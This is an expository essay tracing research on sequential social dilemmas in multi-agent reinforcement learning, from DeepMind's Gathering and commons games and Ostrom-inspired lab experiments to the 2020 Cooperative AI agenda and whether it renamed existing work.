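The finding that matters most to the paper's argument is that larger networks defected more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. This is the expected pattern if larger networks are better at learning difficult behaviour. Defecting in Gathering involves hitting a moving rival, which is harder than collecting apples in peace because collecting hardly depends on what the other player does. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the difficult behaviour, since a wolf can hunt alone and ignore its partner.

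Both games have a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff matrix under some settings, and the replicator equation gives the same predictions whenever the payoffs are the same. Each entry in the matrix is an average score from play between fully trained policies, so it doesn't measure how hard those policies were to learn.

The matrix describes a choice between two finished policies, but an agent in training has to find those policies first and may find only the easier one. This would still be true if the matrix were recalculated for each size of network. There is a fair case for recalculating it, since a larger network could produce better policies, and a more accurate shooter would presumably raise $T$.

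Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. Yasir, Howes and colleagues later provided better evidence for the general point in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024). They trained pairs of independent learners on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. A player gained 25 points for catching the stag with the other player, gained 2 for reaching a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. They made eight versions of the grid by varying where the players and the stag started and how the stag moved.

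In three of the versions, all with a stag that moved at random, the agents learned to gather plants almost exclusively. Yasir and colleagues then trained agents in worlds where plants were worth nothing and moved them to the original worlds. These agents learned to hunt together often enough to earn far more than they could from plants alone. The researchers now had both cooperative and defecting policies for the same worlds, and they built the payoff matrices using DeepMind's procedure, averaging over 5,000 episodes per cell. The row player's payoffs were as follows.

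| What was random | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Stag's movement and players' starting places | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Stag's movement and all starting places | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 |

All three are Stag Hunts, and fairly easy ones. In the first, hunting is the better choice for anyone who expects the partner to hunt more than about one time in ten, and even in the third the threshold is only about one in five. Yet agents that trained from scratch chose the plants. Yasir and colleagues call this the risk-dominant outcome, meaning the safer of the two when a player is unsure what the other will do, but on the usual definition these payoffs make hunting risk-dominant. A game theorist working from the matrices would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agents would hunt.

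Yasir and colleagues also claim that versions of the world with the same kind of matrix can lead to very different strategies. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they built matrices only for the three versions in which agents had settled for plants. They do show that agents can end up hunting or foraging in the same world, with the same matrix, depending on how they were trained.

### Limits of the experiments

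The 2017 definition covers only two players. With five players, each either cooperating or defecting, a full payoff table has 32 cells with five payoffs in each. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) replaced the table with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show a player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting for each number of other players who cooperate. In a dilemma, each player must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player alone cooperates. Defecting must also pay more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The new definition does not fully generalize the old one, because it drops the requirement that mutual cooperation pay more than taking turns exploiting each other.

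Hughes and colleagues also obtained the two kinds of policy differently, by altering the game itself. For example, they prevented some agents from taking apples where few were left. This makes it clearer what counts as cooperating, but the researcher still decides. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers made that decision when they chose the training worlds, and a different choice could have given different matrices.

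A yes-or-no definition also doesn't show how severe a dilemma is. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures severity by the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while still giving away enough to resolve the dilemma. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with DeepMind's payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 keeps a share $k$ and gives the rest to the other, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and $4k$ by defecting. A player facing a defector gets $4(1-k)$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases if $k \le 3/4$, so the players can keep at most three quarters of their rewards. For Markov games, the study estimates this share by training independent learners.

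A less obvious problem is that the payoffs $S$ and $T$ come from matches between policies that never trained together, since the cooperators learned in rich worlds and the defectors in poor ones. Soon afterwards, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), three of whom had also worked on the social dilemma paper, reported evidence in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this can matter a great deal. They trained pairs of independent learners several times under identical conditions, then swapped partners between runs. In laser tag, where players score by hitting each other, the average reward fell by 34 per cent on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. In a version of Gathering without tagging, it fell by less than 1 per cent. The original Gathering has both apples and tagging, so it is hard to say how much of a cooperator's low score against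 a defector came from exploitation and how much from playing with an unfamiliar partner.

There is also some doubt about what the agents represent. In DeepMind's announcement, Leibo and colleagues describe them as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In the paper, they say instead that the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises by habit, because this kind of learning is a leading theory of how animals form habits. The second description fits better, because a fully rational player would consider that shooting at a rival might teach the rival to shoot back, and these agents did not.

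These points limit how far anyone can apply the results to people, but they don't undermine the paper's main result, that the same change to the agents can have opposite effects in games with the same payoff matrix. In the announcement, Leibo and colleagues said they hoped such models would let researchers test policies in simulation and help them understand and control the economy, traffic and the health of the environment. Leibo has continued to pursue these social science concerns. In *Beyond the matrix*, Hertz, Köster and colleagues, including Leibo, review how researchers study people and other agents whose actions change a shared environment. They note that the usual experiments offer only discrete actions and leave little room to vary the environment or the mental demands on participants.

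### Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative agents

In July 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich, two researchers at Facebook, first released *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They wanted to build an agent that does well in a social dilemma against an unknown partner. They took their criteria from Axelrod, so the agent should start by cooperating, avoid being exploited, return to cooperation after a lapse and be simple to understand. They cite the DeepMind experiments as part of a literature on how environments and learning rules affect the outcomes that groups of agents reach, and say that this literature does not usually deal with the design of a single agent.

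Lerer and Peysakhovich used ordinary self-interested training on pairs of simple learners playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner remembered both players' last moves, and the game had a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round. The learners could have found tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs were changed so that cooperating was always the better move and the game was no longer a dilemma. Reciprocity requires memory, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, but memory doesn't stop two learners from settling into mutual defection.

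They therefore built reciprocity into the agent. Their method, approximate Markov tit for tat, trains two policies in advance. The defecting policy comes from agents that each maximise their own reward, and the cooperative policy comes from agents that each receive the sum of both rewards. During a game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. When the partner departs from the cooperative move, the agent simulates the game many times from the partner's actual move and many times from the cooperative one, then adds the difference in the partner's average reward to the total.

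Once the account passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating. Suppose a partner has gained 3 points and loses 1 point, compared with cooperation, on each turn of mutual defection. If the loss has to be more than twice the gain, the agent must defect for seven turns. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, given exact values and large enough losses from mutual defection, even a partner who knows everything about the agent can do no better than to cooperate while the agent is cooperating.

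One of their test games was Coins, which two players play on a five-by-five grid. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each number below is the total reward, averaged over 1,000 games, for the strategy on the left.

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against approximate tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
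| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Approximate tit for tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The four scores for pure cooperation and pure defection satisfy DeepMind's inequalities and make Coins a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a pure cooperator, a player scores higher by defecting (109) than by cooperating (68), but against the new agent, cooperating scores higher (65 versus 32). The agent lost some points to constant defectors because it kept trying to return to cooperation.

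Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a stricter strategy that switched permanently to defection after any move by its partner that the cooperative policy would not have made. It averaged only 2 points against a copy of itself, no better than constant defection. Two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coin, and this difference was enough to trigger defection. The new agent avoided this problem because it evaluated moves by their effect on rewards. When the researchers paired it in Coins with an agent that was still learning, the learner came to cooperate, whereas learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it.

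The two groups defined social dilemmas somewhat differently. Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the players' combined reward, and a game is a dilemma only if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium, meaning that at least one player could gain by switching policy. This definition needs no thresholds, but it excludes the Stag Hunt, where neither player can gain by leaving a joint hunt. DeepMind's definition includes the Stag Hunt because fear alone can keep players from cooperating. Including it suits a study of what learners end up doing, since learners can fail to reach cooperation even where it would be stable.

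## How studies of shared resources entered the research

The apples in Gathering always grow back, so two selfish players can waste time fighting over them but cannot destroy the supply. Fisheries and pastures can run out. They are common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people out of and shrink with use. In July 2017 DeepMind researchers released a study of twelve learning agents that shared such a resource, drawing on decades of work by economists and political scientists. The influence of this work is easier to measure than Axelrod's, because some of it used computer games with human players, and the rules of those games can be compared with DeepMind's.

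### From Gordon's fishery to Ostrom's communities

The economist H. Scott Gordon set out the basic problem in 1954 for a fishery that nobody owns. Each fisher bears only part of the damage that their catch does to the stock, so people keep fishing after the group as a whole has stopped gaining from it. As an invented example, suppose twelve people share a fishery, and one more fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it but lowers the total value of future catches by 3. The catcher bears a twelfth of that loss, or 0.25, and gains 0.75 overall, while the group loses 2. A sole owner would not catch the fish, because they would bear the whole loss.

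In 1968, the biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons. He concluded that users would ruin a shared resource unless an outside authority imposed rules on them.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, disputed this with field evidence. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared existing case studies of irrigation systems, forests, fisheries and animal husbandry, and drew from them eight design principles that she associated with long-lasting resource systems (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011). The principles include letting users take part in changing the rules, starting with small penalties, and providing a cheap way to settle disputes. Some communities in her cases failed, but she claimed that users can avoid the tragedy by organising themselves, and that they often do.

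Ostrom also studied the question in the laboratory with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner. Participants who decided alone and anonymously how much to take from a common pool overharvested substantially, as the theory predicts. They did far better once they could talk face to face, even though their decisions stayed anonymous.

### People harvesting on a screen

A participant in those early experiments made one decision per round, which was how much to take. Fishers also have to decide where to fish and how fast, so Marco Janssen of Arizona State University and his collaborators, including Ostrom, moved the experiment into a kind of video game. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, had groups of five people steer dots around a shared grid and collect green tokens worth a cent each. An empty cell $c$ refilled at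 time $t$ with probability

$$p_c(t) = p\,\frac{n_c(t-1)}{N}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of neighbouring cells that held a token a moment earlier, $N$ is the number of neighbours (eight, away from the edges), and $p$ sets the overall speed. A cell with four full neighbours refills at half the top speed, and a cell with none stays empty. Once a group has cleared the grid, there is nothing more to collect.

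After one round of this, participants in some groups could pay to split the grid into private plots, which the computer enforced imperfectly. About half of them paid. Earnings rose in the round after the plots, but so did inequality.

A second experiment, reported in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010) by Janssen, Ostrom and two others, compared talking with fining. It involved 165 people in 33 groups. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens on a grid. A group that took every token right away would collect only a few more than 210, while a group that kept half the grid full until shortly before the end and then cleared it could collect about 665. Before some periods, participants could chat by text. In some periods, a participant could pay one token to fine someone else two tokens.

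Groups that started without chat or fines emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. In Janssen's statistical model, the baseline harvest was about 298 tokens, and chatting beforehand added about 92. Groups that had chatted earlier in the session still collected more after the chats stopped. Being able to fine others made no significant difference to the harvest. Janssen's explanation is that people fined without a message can't tell whether they took too much, took from the wrong place or moved too fast. Participants who could chat slowed down after a fine, while those who couldn't chat behaved much like participants who hadn't been fined.

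Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, similarly report that people used up the resource rapidly when they could not talk face to face, but made informal arrangements to divide up the space and harvest more slowly when they could.

### DeepMind's commons game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) acknowledge the influence of these experiments in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They describe their environment as similar to the one in Janssen's 2010 study and cite four other papers from the same line of work. They also took up a problem from that work, which was that ordinary game theory could predict what selfish players would do in the old one-decision experiments, but not in a game with moving players and a regrowing resource. They proposed to get predictions by having reinforcement learners play the game.

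Their version replaces tokens with apples and uses a coarser form of Janssen's regrowth rule. DeepMind's next commons game, Harvest, has the same kind of rule with slower growth.

| Game | Which neighbours count | Chance that an empty spot refills, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues, 2008 | The 8 adjacent cells | Proportional to the share that hold tokens; 0 if none do |
| Perolat and colleagues, 2017 | Spots within 2 squares | 0 with no apples nearby; 0.01 with 1 or 2; 0.05 with 3 or 4; 0.1 with more |
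| Hughes and colleagues, 2018 (Harvest) | Spots within 2 squares | 0 with no apples nearby; 0.005 with 1; 0.02 with 2; 0.05 with 3 or more |

In the 2017 game, a harvested apple takes ten steps on average to grow back in a rich patch, and a hundred if only one other apple is nearby. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, the patch stays bare until the episode ends.

Perolat and colleagues mention one notable departure from the human game. Janssen's participants could pay to fine each other, while the agents have a beam that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues consider the beam more realistic because it acts within the game and not just on the score. Gathering had the same kind of beam, and its agents were nearly the same, including the size of their networks and the way their random exploration tapered off. The commons game is in effect Gathering with Janssen's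 ecology and more players. Other changes from the human game get less attention. There are twelve agents instead of five people, each agent sees only a window around itself while the people saw the whole grid, and the agents can't talk to each other.

### Four measures of how a group fares

When one agent learns alone, its reward shows how well it is doing. In a group, each agent can get better at harvesting while everyone's reward falls, so Perolat and colleagues track four measures. Write $R^i$ for the total reward of agent $i$ in an episode, $N$ for the number of agents and $T$ for the number of steps. Then

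$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_{i}R^i}$$

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right], \qquad P=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT-\sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

Here $t^i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ collects a reward, and $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 when agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The examples below use invented numbers.

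- $U$, efficiency, is the reward that the whole group collects per step.
- $E$, equality, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If four players collect 40, 30, 20 and 10 apples, $E$ is 0.75. If one of them takes all hundred, it is 0.25.
- $S$, sustainability, is the average time of collection. Steady harvesting through an episode of 1,000 steps gives about 500. If the apples run out halfway, $S$ drops to about 250.
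- $P$, peace, is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents, 120 hits in 1,000 steps bring it down from 12 to 9.

### From naïvety to tragedy and back

A single agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy, as Gordon's reasoning predicts for a sole owner.

When twelve agents shared the map, they at first wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across, and the group's harvest was already close to its highest level. They then learned to head for the denser patches and stopped using the beam, which seemed to do them no good. Perolat and colleagues call this phase naïvety. After about 900 episodes, it gave way to a phase they call tragedy. The agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about 500 steps into an episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when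 they had moved at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500, in the phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. The agents learned that when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for the shooter. They then began to shoot when apples were more and more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels, because several agents were out of the game at any moment and the apples had time to regrow.

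Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful mechanism for promoting sustainable use of a commons. Their own comparison supports a narrower claim, because when they disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, even after long training. It seems that the agents in the main experiment learned to shoot each other, and that the apples then lasted mostly because fewer agents were harvesting. Janssen's participants could not remove anyone, so their failure to improve without talking does not contradict this result. They also had only a few four-minute periods to learn in, while the agents had thousands of episodes.

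### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and earned more than they did. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. The agent with the beam had made the territory its own, so it would bear the loss from any overharvesting there.

Perolat and colleagues compare this with territories in real lobster fisheries and with experiments by Janssen and Ostrom. They say territories "emerged spontaneously" in those experiments, which is misleading. Janssen and Ostrom report in their own summary that people divided up the space after talking face to face, and that groups that could not talk ran through the resource quickly. The agent's territory may look similar on a map, but the agent held it by force rather than by agreement.

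Walls made it easier for agents to keep others out. Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam again and used walls to divide the map into regions. If each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to guard one took far more than its share for a long time. The others eventually caught up where the regions were equally rich, but not where one region grew apples faster. With extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage. Janssen and colleagues had also found more inequality after people had used private plots, so the results for agents and people are similar in this respect.

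### Schelling diagrams

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to analyse these incentives with game theory, and Hughes and colleagues later built the diagrams into their definition of a dilemma. The diagrams come from a 1973 paper by Schelling on choices such as whether to wear a hockey helmet. In these diagrams, the players are interchangeable, so it matters how many others make each choice but not which ones.

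A table can also show the two curves. In a group of five, for example, each cooperator might give up 4 points to give every player, including itself, 2 points.

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Each player gets 6 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, but a player always gets 2 more by defecting. This makes the game a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the reason to defect is fear at the left end of the table and greed at the right end.

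Perolat and colleagues plotted the rewards of agents with and without the beam. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with the beam however many others had it, so in equilibrium all twelve would use it. But the group's total reward was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Twelve non-taggers earned less because their unchecked harvesting ruined the supply. Peaceful behaviour, which had counted as cooperation in Gathering, was therefore a poor definition of cooperation here. When Hughes and colleagues tested Harvest, they defined cooperation as leaving apples alone where few remained.

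### Cleanup, Harvest and the dislike of inequality

Harvest is the commons game with five agents and a different punishment. Hughes and colleagues brought back the fine, which takes 1 point from the agent that uses it and 50 from its target. This is much harsher than the fine in Janssen's experiment, where one participant gave up one token to make another lose two.

They paired it with a new game, Cleanup, in which the problem is getting someone to work. Apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water, slowing the apples' growth and, beyond a certain level, stopping it. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean the water. An agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean. Hughes and colleagues point out that people face a similar choice when they organise the yearly maintenance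 of an irrigation system. To check that Cleanup was a social dilemma, the researchers took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward.

Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal because the best policy over a short enough period is always to defect. The harm comes later, and a reinforcement learner has trouble connecting that harm with its own much earlier actions. Ordinary self-interested agents failed in both games.

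The proposed remedy came from economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had suggested in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, including those in their own favour. In their model a player with payoff $r_i$ in a group of $N$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

The first term is the player's own payoff. $B_i$ is the sum of how far the player is behind each player who has more, divided by $N-1$, the number of other players. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much being behind hurts, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. $A_i$ is the sum of how far the player is ahead of each player who has less, also divided by $N-1$. Its weight, $\beta_i$, sets how much being ahead hurts, which they liken to guilt.

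Suppose a player has 6 points and the other four have 10, 8, 4 and 2. The player is behind two of them by 4 and 2 points, and ahead of the other two by 2 and 4, so both gaps total 6. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of $\alpha=5$ and a guilt weight of $\beta=0.05$. Envy then subtracts $\frac{5}{4}\times 6=7.5$ points and guilt subtracts $\frac{0.05}{4}\times 6=0.075$. A player with only envy would be left with −1.5 points, and one with only guilt would have 5.925.

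Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in a Markov game rewards arrive at different moments. An agent that has just eaten an apple would count as ahead of everyone for a single step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor and $\lambda$ is another setting that controls the fading. These totals replace the payoffs in the envy and guilt terms, and each agent can see everyone's total.

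The fading totals help explain why a weight as small as 0.05 can matter. If an agent is level with the others and eats one apple, it takes a small guilt penalty on every step until its lead has faded. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.96, these penalties would add up to $0.05/(1-0.96)=1.25$ points, more than the apple was worth. Envy has its effect by leading agents to fine others. An envious agent that is ten apples behind one rival, and level with the rest, loses 12.5 points on every step. By giving up 1 point, it can take 50 off the rival's total and end most of that loss.

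Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to earn a high collective reward, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not help there, because fining a free-rider does not clean the water. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy made a large difference even when just one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for taking too much, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to the fines.

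When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy and guilt signals, the benefits disappeared. This supports their view that the signals work because they reach an agent while it is still misbehaving. They acknowledge that agents with the guilt signal are easy to exploit, so the signal is effective only when most of the group has it.

They also rebuilt the dictator game, a laboratory test in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Guilty agents gave apples away and selfish ones never did, as Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts for people. The researchers had written this guilt into the agents' reward, so the result suggests that the formula still works in its new setting but doesn't explain where a sense of fairness comes from.

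### Arbitrary rules and who enforces them

By 2020 DeepMind researchers were also borrowing from the study of norms. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a pointless rule could help a group enforce a useful one. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and an agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry starting a hundred steps later. The delay made it very hard for agents to work out which colour was poisonous.

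In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could give up 20 points to punish another, who then lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third set of runs a harmless berry was taboo as well.

Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with taboos first stopped punishing the innocent, then became good at catching offenders, and only then stopped eating forbidden berries. Adding a second, harmless taboo (the "silly rule") sped this up. Late in training, agents with two taboos broke them less often in total than agents with one, and they ate less poison throughout. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into indiscriminate punishment, but no group with two did. Köster and colleagues think the harmless taboo gave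 the agents more practice at punishing. Enforcing it also lowered the agents' scores, and the group's overall reward was higher with two taboos only in the middle stages of training.

The theory behind this came largely from Köster's coauthor Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. She and the political scientist Barry Weingast had described a system of norms as a shared classification of acts as punishable or not, and a way of getting people to enforce it. Köster and colleagues built the classification into the environment, and they admit that their agents did not produce any rules. They also made correct punishment profitable, so the berry game largely removes a difficulty that groups faced in Janssen's experiment. There, a person who fined someone always lost a token, so a group had to find members willing to accept that loss.

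### What DeepMind took over and what it left out

DeepMind's games would have been different without Janssen's regrowth rule, Schelling's diagrams, Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and Hadfield and Weingast's account of norms. Perolat and colleagues cite Gordon and Hardin only for general background, and their code doesn't depend on either. Ostrom's book defined the problem and gave evidence that people sometimes solve it, but none of her eight principles became a rule of the game. Her practical influence came mostly through the on-screen experiments she designed with Janssen.

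DeepMind's model leaves out much of what Ostrom thought essential. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that people bargain, try to build a consensus and take their disputes to local officials, while the agents "can't do anything like that." *Governing the Commons* is largely about users who make their own rules, but DeepMind's programmers set the rules for the agents. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Ostrom also stressed the central role of trust in coping with social dilemmas. The agents can't trust one another because they treat each other as part of the environment.

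Communication is the most striking omission, because it made by far the biggest difference in the human experiments. Fines alone achieved little there, yet DeepMind kept fines and beams. Perolat and colleagues wanted to know how much human sophistication a group needs, so it made sense to start with very little. But their agents couldn't talk to each other, so the results can't show that Ostrom was wrong about the value of talking.

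Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), a group outside DeepMind, soon added communication between agents. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, they modelled four automatic valves that draw on one water supply. Systems in which the valves could learn to exchange messages tended to cooperate more, although most still settled on inefficient outcomes. These messages are very different from discussion at a village meeting, and Pretorius and colleagues say they are interested in engineered systems, in contrast to DeepMind's research programme on human-like agents.

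None of the 38 works that Perolat and colleagues cite belongs to AI-safety decision theory. The silly-rules study, however, grew out of safety research. Hadfield and her co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell were both affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, and the idea came from a 2019 paper they wrote with McKane Andrus that has "AI alignment" in its title. But the study concerns how groups enforce norms, and it came three years after the first experiments.

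## The view that Cooperative AI gave existing research a new name

Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the silly-rules study, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with Dafoe and six others. The paper, which appeared at the end of 2020, reports no experiments with agents. It argues that AI researchers should treat cooperation as a subject in its own right, and it names that subject Cooperative AI. According to the relabelling view, little besides the name was new, because multi-agent researchers had already studied cooperation for decades. The paper explicitly denies this, though it also contains much of the best evidence for it.

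### Authors and drafts

Seven of the eight authors had posts at DeepMind. Four of them, Edward Hughes, Kevin McKee, Leibo and Thore Graepel, had worked together on the Harvest and Cleanup experiments, and Leibo and Graepel had also worked on the 2017 paper. The new name would therefore cover earlier experiments by half the authors. The lead author, Allan Dafoe, fits the relabelling view less well, since he came from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and not from DeepMind's multi-agent research.

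Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019. From 4 June 2020 they circulated a short statement to possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They published the statement, which already uses the term "Cooperative AI", on 1 September and dated the finished agenda 15 December. They do not reproduce the 2019 draft, so its date shows when they began writing but not when they chose the name. Their reference list dates the workshop statement to September 2019, but this is almost certainly a mistake, as the same list dates an article about coronavirus apps to April 2019.

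### How the agenda describes earlier research

Dafoe and colleagues review earlier work mainly as a history of multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with interacting programs. They begin with simulations from the 1970s and 1980s, including work by Schelling and by Axelrod and Hamilton, then cover auctions, disaster response and automated negotiation, and finally agents that learn. After this review, they write that it is time to "reinvigorate research on Cooperative AI". The word "reinvigorate" implies that the field already existed, so in that sentence at least, the new name refers to the old research.

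Dafoe and colleagues also credit a 1997 paper by the computer scientist Sarit Kraus. She argued that researchers should draw on several disciplines and study mixed-motive problems, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as well as problems where everyone wants the same thing. Kraus sorted the research by how far the agents' interests coincide, whether they can build institutions, how many of them there are, whether they are people or machines, and the resources that communication and computation require. Dafoe and colleagues say that these dimensions recur in their own paper. It has sections on common interest, kinds of agents, communication and institutions, so a good part of its framework was more than twenty years old.

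This history's authors say that it leans heavily towards multi-agent research, which is where most of them came from, so it is good evidence of their background but weaker evidence of everything they drew on.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that the name "Cooperative AI" conveys the social goal of the research, while labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction" do not. They want to add cooperation to a list that includes safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, all areas of AI research named after what researchers hope to achieve. Their argument strongly supports the relabelling view, because it assumes that the same cluster of research could go by either kind of name.

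But calling sequential social dilemma research "Cooperative AI" also changes what it seems to be for. Cooperative AI is meant to improve joint welfare, while the 2017 team only wanted to describe what self-interested agents learn. Their experiments qualify because Dafoe and colleagues also include AI research "for insight relevant to problems of cooperation" among the field's goals. A reader who knows the 2017 work only as Cooperative AI could easily assume that the team set out to build cooperative agents.

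In the agenda, Dafoe and colleagues also cite the 2017 paper only once, as an example of research on cooperation among artificial agents, next to a 2007 paper on how networked machines can reach agreement. They cite the Harvest and Cleanup study in a list of work on norms, and do not cite the twelve-agent commons study. Most of the agenda concerns other topics, such as negotiation, voting, machine translation, cryptography and auction design. They therefore placed their own experiments within a much broader field rather than renaming them.

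### What the agenda cites from AI-safety decision theory

Two of the roughly 475 entries in the reference list belong to AI-safety decision theory. One is the 2014 paper on robust cooperation by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, which grew out of MIRI's workshop. The other is a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch, who extended that line of work to programs with limited computing resources. No entry deals with timeless, updateless or functional decision theory.

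Dafoe and colleagues cite both papers in a single sentence about "more radically cooperative solution concepts". They name two such concepts, superrationality and program equilibrium. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike will expect to make the same choice, and will therefore cooperate. Program equilibrium comes from a 2004 paper by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, whom they cite first. They also cite Craig Gentry's thesis on computing with encrypted data, but its connection to program equilibrium is hard to see.

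The decision-theory papers would have been useful elsewhere in the agenda. In the agenda's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. If one player promises to cooperate no matter what, the other gets 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. But if the first player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues regard the difficulty of making such conditional promises binding as one of the main obstacles to cooperation.

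Programs that read each other's code are one way to make such a promise, and Barasz and Critch both worked on this. But when Dafoe and colleagues discuss how agents could bind themselves, they turn to reputation, contracts, trusted third parties and tamper-resistant hardware. Their sources there are largely economists, political scientists and computer scientists, and they cite neither Barasz nor Critch. This suggests that they knew the decision-theory work but did not build on it. (They thank Critch for his input, so it was not for want of contact.)

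Other research from the AI safety community appears more often. About a dozen of the references are on safety or alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users intend, and many of these concern how machines can learn human preferences. More than one group was also calling for work on cooperation in 2020. A footnote on similar recent statements cites a 2020 research agenda by Critch and David Krueger on AI and human existential safety, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as coming from the AI safety community and as emphasising problems of cooperation "in part". The footnote also cites a paper on AI and cooperation from the Computing Community Consortium, a body that represents American computer scientists.

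### The authors' reply

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated the view that they were only renaming existing research, and rejected it. They say they are proposing more than an "umbrella term" for existing areas, and that it is a mistake to define fields by which ones contain others. Someone who hears biology called applied chemistry, for instance, doesn't learn much about biology. They prefer to see a field as a bet on where productive conversations lie. Their own bet is that researchers in scattered areas would achieve more if they worked on a common problem, shared a theory and vocabulary, and had regular contact with people who study cooperation outside AI.

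They say that the field comes partly from multi-agent research and partly from work on human-machine interaction and AI alignment, but is not equivalent to either. It differs from multi-agent research in emphasis, since it would shift attention from zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, to social dilemmas. DeepMind and others had become famous for their work on zero-sum games such as chess, Go and StarCraft.

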